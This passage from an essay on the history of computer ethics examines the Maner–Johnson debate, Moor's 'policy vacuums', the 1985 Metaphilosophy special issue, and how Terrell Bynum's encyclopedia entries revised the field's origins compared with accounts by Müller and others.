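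By 1996 Maner also no longer thought that problems computers merely aggravate deserved special status. In 1980 and 1985 he had counted them as part of the case for a separate field. The salami theft looks like one of these problems, since the computer mainly makes embezzlement easier to commit and harder to spot. Maner might therefore have to give up that example under his new standard.

Maner's example of software copying is stronger. An official at Brown University had reportedly called software piracy "ethically indistinguishable from shoplifting". Maner disagrees, because shoplifting deprives the shop of an item, while copying a program leaves the owner's copy intact. Photocopying a book is not quite the same as copying software either, because photocopies get worse with each generation and copies of a file do not.

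Johnson supports her side of the argument with the example of software. People had disputed property for centuries, but before computers nobody could have imagined that a series of steps, translated into ones and zeros, might be worth owning. She accepts that the issue is unique in that sense. She also rejects the idea that lawyers and judges can simply apply the old rules, since software did not fit them and they may not be the best rules. She argues more broadly that computers change the "instrumentation" of an action, her term for how people carry it out. For example, spoken words normally vanish, but the same words in an email stay on the system until someone removes them.

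By this stage Johnson had conceded most of Maner's weaker claim, and they disagreed mainly about what followed from it. Maner says that the lack of a good analogy "forces us to discover new moral values" and new principles, while Johnson says that no new ethical theory is necessary. She asks readers to imagine visitors from space who sometimes behave strangely, and argues that people could call this behaviour immoral only if it resembled something they already condemned, such as killing or lying. Her argument shows that a new problem must connect with old moral ideas before anyone can recognise it as a moral problem, but not that the old ideas are enough to solve it. Her view is also difficult to refute, because categories such as harm and property are broad enough to cover almost anything.

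Even so, Johnson has the stronger argument on these examples. Maner derives some new duties from them, such as a duty to find better ways of testing software, but he does not identify any new value that they force people to discover. He also admits that after fifteen years researchers had not found enough core issues to define the field.

Bynum credits Maner and Johnson with starting this debate and says that Maner's 1995 address drew others in. Some sceptics had joined it earlier. *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990), published in *Social Philosophy Today*, argues that moral philosophers try to build broad theories and that computer ethics involves no such work.

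### Moor's policy vacuums

Maner ends his paper with a question from Donald Gotterbarn, a specialist in professional ethics. Gotterbarn asks why there should be computer ethics when there is no printing-press ethics or tractor ethics, even though the printing press, the telephone and the tractor all changed society.

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, had already proposed an answer. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, argues that computers are revolutionary because they are "logically malleable". People can make a computer do any task that they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. They can also let its internal states stand for anything they like, including words, votes and money. This makes a computer much less limited than a machine such as a tractor. Moor rejects price and abundance as explanations because pencils are also cheap and plentiful,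 and he rejects size and speed because electric can openers became smaller and faster without anyone calling them revolutionary.

Maner illustrates this idea with Alan Groverman, nicknamed "Stats", a football fan with quadriplegia who keeps players' averages in his head because he cannot hold a pencil. Groverman could work a computer with his voice, a pointer on his head or a stick in his mouth. Programmers could also adjust the operating system to suit him, but nobody could adapt a bicycle that far. Maner concludes that the duty to make computers accessible is broad because computers are so adaptable.

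Malleable machines let people do things that they could not do before, and often there is no adequate rule about whether or how to do them. Moor calls this a policy vacuum. He thinks philosophers usually cannot fill it just by applying a moral theory, because there is often a conceptual muddle as well, and nobody can write a sensible rule for a thing until they know what kind of thing it is.

Moor's example is a policy to protect computer programs. Such a policy depends on what kind of thing a program is, although it first looks like a routine question about intellectual property. A program might be more like an idea or an algorithm, which nobody owns. If someone can own it, it might be the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which patents cover. It is also unclear whether the version that a machine reads is a copy of the version that a programmer reads.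 The answers affect what counts as copying, since they determine when two programs are the same. Johnson later took up this example and added that lawmakers had no correct answer to discover, and that by deciding that copyright applied, they partly decided what software was.

Moor's theory also excludes some cases that involve computers. If a burglar steals computers from an office, for example, the case does not belong to computer ethics because the rule against burglary is clear.

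Moor expected many more policy vacuums as computers became part of ordinary institutions. In the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people were still voting in more than half the states. Because such projections can affect whether people vote, the question changed from how efficiently computers count votes to "What is a fair election?"

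Malleability explains well why computers keep producing policy vacuums and so raise so many ethical questions. It is less good at showing that these questions are of a special kind, because a policy vacuum can follow almost any powerful invention. Johnson points out that organ transplants, cloning and nuclear power also gave people new choices to evaluate.

Moor knew that not everyone shared his vision of a computer revolution, so in *What Is Computer Ethics?* he adds a second argument that does not need it. People usually see what goes into a computer and what comes out, but not what happens in between. He describes three ways in which this can matter:

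- Invisible abuse is the deliberate use of hidden operations to do wrong. The theft of rounded-off interest is one case. Another is a Texas oil company that kept losing auctions for drilling rights in Alaska until it found that a rival was tapping its data lines.
- Invisible programming values are choices that a programmer builds into a program, sometimes without noticing. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, favoured the company's own flights. The simulator that trained operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant never produced two independent faults at once, which is what happened in the 1979 accident.
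- Invisible complex calculation is work that is too long for anyone to check by hand. In 1976 computers spent more than a thousand hours proving that four colours are enough for any map. Moor asks how far people should trust such calculations when the subject is a nuclear launch.

The second kind is probably the most original, because it shows that a program can be unfair even if nobody intended it to be. An airline program, for example, has to list flights in some order, and any order favors some flights over others.

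Moor later added "core values", such as life, health, security and knowledge, which every community needs to survive. In "just consequentialism" (1999), he proposed that people first reject any policy that all rational, impartial people would consider unjust, and then choose a good one from the rest by considering the consequences.

In his 2001 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bynum calls Moor's 1985 definition "the best available" because it does not depend on any one philosopher's theory, works with many methods, and reflects how technological revolutions unfold. It is also much broader than Maner's. Southern Connecticut State University's *What is Computer Ethics?* records that Maner kept computer ethics separate from the sociology of computing and from technology assessment, whereas Moor includes the "nature and social impact" of computers in his definition. Bynum's reasons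 are fair, but the definition is so broad that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept it and still disagree about how to fill every policy vacuum. This may be why Moor added the core values and the test of impartiality.

Moor's ideas have also affected how Bynum presents Wiener. Bynum says he borrowed from Moor when he wrote out the steps of Wiener's method, including the step of clarifying vague terms. Wiener seems to anticipate Moor so closely partly because of Bynum's wording.

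### The 1985 special issue

In 1983 Bynum held an essay competition on computer ethics to build a special issue of *Metaphilosophy*. Moor's essay won, as an editor's footnote on its first page confirms, and appeared in the issue in October 1985. Blackwell also published the issue as a book, *Computers and Ethics*.

The other main articles dealt with narrower questions. Johnson asked whether anyone should own computer programs. She criticised the utilitarian arguments for ownership and John Locke's argument that people own what they make by their labour. Snapper considered whether the law should ever hold a machine liable for harm. William Bechtel suggested that a computer able to adapt to its environment might one day bear moral responsibility for its decisions. Dan Lloyd imagined conscious machines whose rights might conflict with human values. Maner and Philip Pecorino proposed a college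 course. Mitcham's list of the contents includes nothing by Parker, whose work Bynum credits with relaunching the field.

Bynum says the issue quickly became the best-selling in the journal's history, but he gives no figures. Some independent evidence suggests that it reached people outside philosophy. Bruce Sesnovich, who worked at the computer company Data General, reviewed it for the Boston newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and circulated the review online in May 1986. He found the philosophy "tough going" but recommended the issue as "an excellent first source" for newcomers.

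## 1999 to 2026: how Bynum revised the history and how others tell it

By the late 1990s computer ethics had its own textbooks and conferences, and Bynum used its history to ask what would become of the field. He ended both his 2000 essay and his 2001 encyclopedia entry with forecasts by Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska and Deborah Johnson, who each expected computer ethics to disappear as a separate branch of ethics.

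### Two forecasts

Górniak presented her forecast at ETHICOMP95. In a passage Bynum quotes, she argued that Bentham and Kant developed their theories in response to the printing press, so the computer revolution was likely to produce a new theory too. She expected it to be global, covering both the whole earth and "the totality of human actions and relations", not just what people do with computers. She did not say what its principles would be.

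The parallel answers Donald Gotterbarn's question of why there is no printing-press ethics. On Górniak's view there is one, and philosophy students learn it as the ethics of Kant and Bentham. But printing spread through Europe in the second half of the fifteenth century, and Kant and Bentham published their main works on ethics in the 1780s. If computers change ethics as slowly as printing did, it will take about three hundred years to find out whether the forecast is right.

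Her other argument, that rules for a worldwide network fail unless nearly everyone respects them, shows a need for agreement. But people often fail to reach agreements they need, such as limits on fishing in the open sea. People can also accept the same rule for different reasons. A Kantian, a utilitarian and a Confucian could all condemn breaking into a hospital's computers without giving up their theories.

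Johnson described a future in which "computer ethics as such disappears" because it has become ordinary ethics, in a keynote address at ETHICOMP99 in Rome. Bynum explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of August 2001 that, in Johnson's view, people stop noticing a technology once it is part of everyday life and then no longer need a special name for the moral questions it raises.

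In 2000 Bynum called Johnson's forecast "essentially the opposite" of Górniak's view, because Johnson expected the old theories to absorb computer ethics, not give way to it. A year later, in the encyclopedia entry, he called the forecast a different kind of claim from Górniak's but "not inconsistent with it", and did not mention that he had changed his mind. He now took Johnson to be predicting only that the name "computer ethics" would fall out of use, which could happen whichever theory prevailed.

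The 2000 version seems closer to what Johnson and Górniak believed. Johnson had argued for years that computers raise only new species of old moral problems, and Górniak could not have agreed with that. However, the words Bynum quotes from Johnson's address are neutral about theory.

The disagreement also matters for how Bynum set a revolutionary group of Wiener, Maner and Górniak against Johnson in 2000. Maner fits awkwardly in that group. He claimed in 1995 that computers force people to discover new values, but Bynum wrote in 2001 that Maner, like Johnson, recommended analysing cases with utilitarian and Kantian ethics, the theories Górniak expected to fade.

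James Moor, who had given the best-known explanation of why computers are revolutionary, appears on neither side. He took a middle position. In a passage that Müller quotes, Moor predicted that work on computers would leave future ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured". He also expected people to keep treating these issues as computer ethics even after computers were built invisibly into their clothes and walls.

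Johnson was partly right about the name. Müller thinks "computer ethics" now sounds dated, because it draws attention to machines that people no longer see as separate boxes. But new names such as digital ethics, data ethics and the ethics of AI have replaced it, so people evidently still want to single these questions out. Johnson seemed to want a separate field in 2008. In her foreword to Himma and Tavani's handbook, she described pressure on the field to split up or merge into areas such as media studies and business ethics, and she praised the book because it "aims to keep the field whole". She may have expected the field to dissolve eventually without wanting that soon.

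Bynum came to favour Górniak's view. In the 2015 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he writes that she "may well be right" and that two theories developed since 1995 appear to confirm her forecast. One is by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who treats everything that exists as an informational object with at least some moral worth, so even a plant or a piece of software has a small claim to respect. Floridi calls damage to such objects "entropy" and holds that people ought to prevent it. The other theory is Bynum's own "Flourishing Ethics", which combines ideas from Aristotle, Wiener, Moor and Floridi.

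This is weak confirmation. Bynum himself says that Floridi wants to supplement the older theories, not replace them, whereas Górniak expected a replacement. Also, someone who finds a forecast plausible can write a theory of the kind it describes without making the forecast true. Górniak predicted an ethic that most of humanity would accept, and Bynum offers no evidence that either theory is that widely accepted.

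### What Bynum cut

Bynum changed the middle of the story even more than the ending. In the text of 14 August 2001, he calls Donn Parker "the next important milestone" after Wiener. He also gives Joseph Weizenbaum a paragraph, saying that Weizenbaum's book, MIT courses and speeches around the country inspired many thinkers and projects. By the 1980s, he says, Parker, Weizenbaum, Maner and others had laid the foundation for an academic discipline. The encyclopedia's archive still had this text in 2007.

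By spring 2009 Bynum had rewritten the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under a new title, probably in 2008, since the new bibliography includes books from that year. The main text goes straight from Wiener to Maner's medical ethics course in 1976 and names neither Parker nor Weizenbaum. Bynum left both men out of the main text again when he revised the entry in October 2015, though its bibliography still lists Weizenbaum's 1976 book and three works by Parker. The 2015 version was still in use in January 2018, when a reader printed a copy with that revision date at the top.

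After the cuts, Bynum says that Gotterbarn helped to write the third version of the ACM's code, but he no longer mentions the first, which Parker had worked on. The 2009 table of contents still lists "The Metaethics of Computer Ethics", the section that had contained the two forecasts, but the section itself is gone. Bynum moved Górniak's forecast to another part of the entry and dropped Johnson's.

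| Version | Parker and Weizenbaum | The forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bynum, summer 2000 | Both | Górniak and Johnson, as opposites |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, August 2001 | Both | Górniak and Johnson, as compatible |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by spring 2009 | Neither in the main text | Górniak only |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, October 2015 | Only in the bibliography | Górniak only, who "may well be right" |

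Bynum gives no reason for dropping Parker and Weizenbaum. He may have wanted to concentrate on theory. He describes most of the new entry as an account of "the history of ideas", and he had already written that Parker worked without a general theoretical framework. That would not explain why he dropped Weizenbaum, whose book is full of ideas. He may instead have needed the space, because the part on Wiener grew from a few paragraphs into a long account of human nature, metaphysics, justice, cultural relativism and method.

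Bynum probably had not decided that the years between Wiener and Maner were unimportant. The library record for his 2008 handbook chapter lists a section called "Computer Ethics Developments after Wiener and before Maner". The handbook's preface is dated August 2007, so he must have written the chapter not long before he rewrote the entry.

Still, far more students are likely to read a free online encyclopedia than an expensive handbook. They learn from the current entry that nearly twenty years passed before other scholars and the public noticed the problems Wiener had foreseen, but not who noticed them. Its account of the field's early history leaves out the codes of conduct, the computer crimes and the alarm over ELIZA, so Maner seems to start from nothing.

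### Other beginnings

The 2008 handbook contains two different accounts of how the field began. Bynum's chapter opens with Wiener in the 1940s, while Johnson's foreword says that the field began to emerge in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Johnson mentions Weizenbaum's book alongside studies of privacy such as Alan Westin and Michael Baker's *Data Banks in a Free Society* (1972), but she does not mention Wiener, Parker or Maner.

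Johnson's omission of Maner and Wiener is weak evidence of what she thought of their work, since a foreword is short and she had certainly not forgotten Maner, her old colleague and opponent. But the foreword shows that one of the field's main authors could describe its beginnings without feeling a need to mention Wiener.

John Weckert made yet another selection for his 2007 anthology. According to Routledge's table of contents, the history section opens with an article by Bynum about Wiener and includes work by Moor, Parker and Weizenbaum, but nothing by Maner or Johnson. Bynum was about to cut Parker and Weizenbaum from his own account while keeping Maner and Johnson. Weckert's choice may be partly practical, since an editor can reprint an article more easily than a teaching kit or a textbook.

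Vincent Müller's 2022 history starts much earlier than any of these. Müller argues that many of the field's concerns are older than computers, noting that privacy and the power of information already matter in village gossip. Prussian postal rules protected the privacy of letters in the early eighteenth century, and American electrical engineers adopted principles of professional conduct before anyone had built an electronic computer. His argument fits the history of the ACM, which adapted its 1966 guidelines from an engineers' code. For Müller, computer ethics inherited most of its first topics, and Wiener is one of several people who worried about control by machines.

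Müller also explains the timing better than Bynum, who stresses that Wiener was ahead of everyone else. Müller observes that the field took shape just as computers were moving from laboratories into offices and homes. Once ethics was a regular part of computer science degrees, universities had to hire people to teach it, and those teachers needed textbooks. In 1950 there were very few computers and no such jobs. Few scholars of that time would ever have encountered a case where Wiener's questions arose, so they could leave them alone without being short-sighted.

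Müller and Bynum differ on who first used the name "computer ethics". Müller thinks it was probably Johnson, in an article for engineers about a new area of study for their students, and adds that people sometimes credit Maner. Bynum and Maner date Maner's use of the name to 1976. The two claims may not conflict, because Müller cites a published article, while Maner was referring to his name for a subject he wanted to teach. Johnson and Maner were also colleagues, so she could have gotten the name from him.

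Müller is also less positive than Bynum, who describes "exponential growth". He says that digital ethics stayed at the margins of philosophy until a few years before he wrote, and that, as far as he could tell, leading journals such as *Mind* and *Ethics* had never published a paper on it. The two accounts could both be right if the field grew quickly outside the main philosophy departments.

Müller writes that a detailed history of digital ethics "is yet to be written". His own account is not fully independent of Bynum's, since he cites Bynum on Wiener and takes Johnson's forecast from Bynum.

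### The view from inside

Müller's chapter also shows why a history written by a participant is useful. He describes Johnson's 1999 address as unpublished, although Bynum's 2001 bibliography says it appeared in the anthology *Readings in CyberEthics*. He also expands CEPE, the name of a conference series, as the European Council of the Paint, Printing Ink and Artists' Colours Industry, when it stands for Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry. Bynum gets the name right, as one would expect from someone who knew the people who ran the series.

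Bynum wants to credit Wiener as the founder of computer ethics, but he also reports that Maner did not know Wiener's work on the subject. His testimony on this point is easier to trust because it hurts his own case.

The problem with Bynum writing the history of a field he helped build shows more in what he selects. In the rewritten entry, the section on growth is largely about his own research centre, the 1991 conference he organised with Maner, and ETHICOMP. He is open about his involvement and calls himself "the present author". Campaigning groups such as Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility get only part of a sentence. An outsider might also have treated Górniak's forecast as less central. She presented it in a paper at a conference Bynum had helped to organise, and he and Simon Rogerson edited the volume that contains the paper.

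Bynum's history also centers on America. He writes that the field grew first in America, then in Europe and then globally, and Europe enters his account mainly in 1995 with ETHICOMP. In the 2009 version, he says the conferences in Tokyo and in Kunming, China, were meant to help spread interest in the subject to Asia, which gives the impression that this interest had to come from elsewhere.

Müller gives a German example that doesn't fit this pattern. Before the age of personal computers, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted that computers would transform people's lives, and asked how anyone could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". He wanted scientists to swear something like the Hippocratic oath. Soon afterwards he became the founding director of a Max Planck institute for research into life in a scientific and technical world. Weizsäcker did not call this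 computer ethics, but Bynum counts Wiener's work even though Wiener did not use the name either, so he has no obvious reason to leave out Weizsäcker's.

Even within America, Bynum's history deals almost entirely with computer ethics and not engineering ethics. O'Connell and Herkert, in *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics*, describe the two fields as developing there mostly on "parallel, but separate paths", with a few people contributing to both.

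### Can someone found a field that ignores him?

In 2001 Bynum wrote that no discipline known as computer ethics existed from the 1940s through the 1960s, despite the work of Wiener and Parker. In later versions of his history, he writes that the field has existed since the late 1940s, "when Norbert Wiener created it". One objection is that the people who built the field did not start from Wiener's work.

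Between the 2009 and 2015 versions, Bynum added the answer that Wiener was too far ahead of his time for others to follow his lead, which is also his explanation for the neglect. This explains why others ignored Wiener, but not why he counts as the creator of what other people built later.

People call Gregor Mendel the founder of genetics, although almost nobody took up his 1866 work on heredity until 1900, when several botanists came across it after getting similar results. Geneticists then built their subject on his laws. Wiener's case differs because computer ethics already had its textbook, its best-known theory and its conferences when Bynum began to publish on Wiener in 1999, thirty-five years after Wiener's death.

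Bynum could make a better defence by dropping "created" and keeping "foundation". A foundation can be a justification that someone works out separately from the field it supports. Gottlob Frege, whom Bynum had translated, published *The Foundations of Arithmetic* in 1884, long after people began doing arithmetic. In this sense, Wiener's principles could support computer ethics even if Maner, Johnson and Moor had never heard of them.

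But to support that claim, Bynum would need separate evidence that the later authors' conclusions follow from Wiener's principles, or are better supported with them than without them. The similarity between Wiener's method and Moor's is weak evidence, since Bynum borrowed from Moor when he wrote out Wiener's steps. Bynum also says that the publications of 1985 gave the field "a conceptual foundation", which makes it less clear what Wiener's foundation contributed.

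Wiener may also have influenced the field in ways Bynum hasn't traced. Weizenbaum is the most promising person to check, because he worked at MIT, as Wiener had, and wrote about some of the same dangers. If Weizenbaum took ideas from Wiener and passed them on to the many thinkers he inspired, Wiener would have influenced the field through him. Bynum's rewritten entry no longer includes Weizenbaum.
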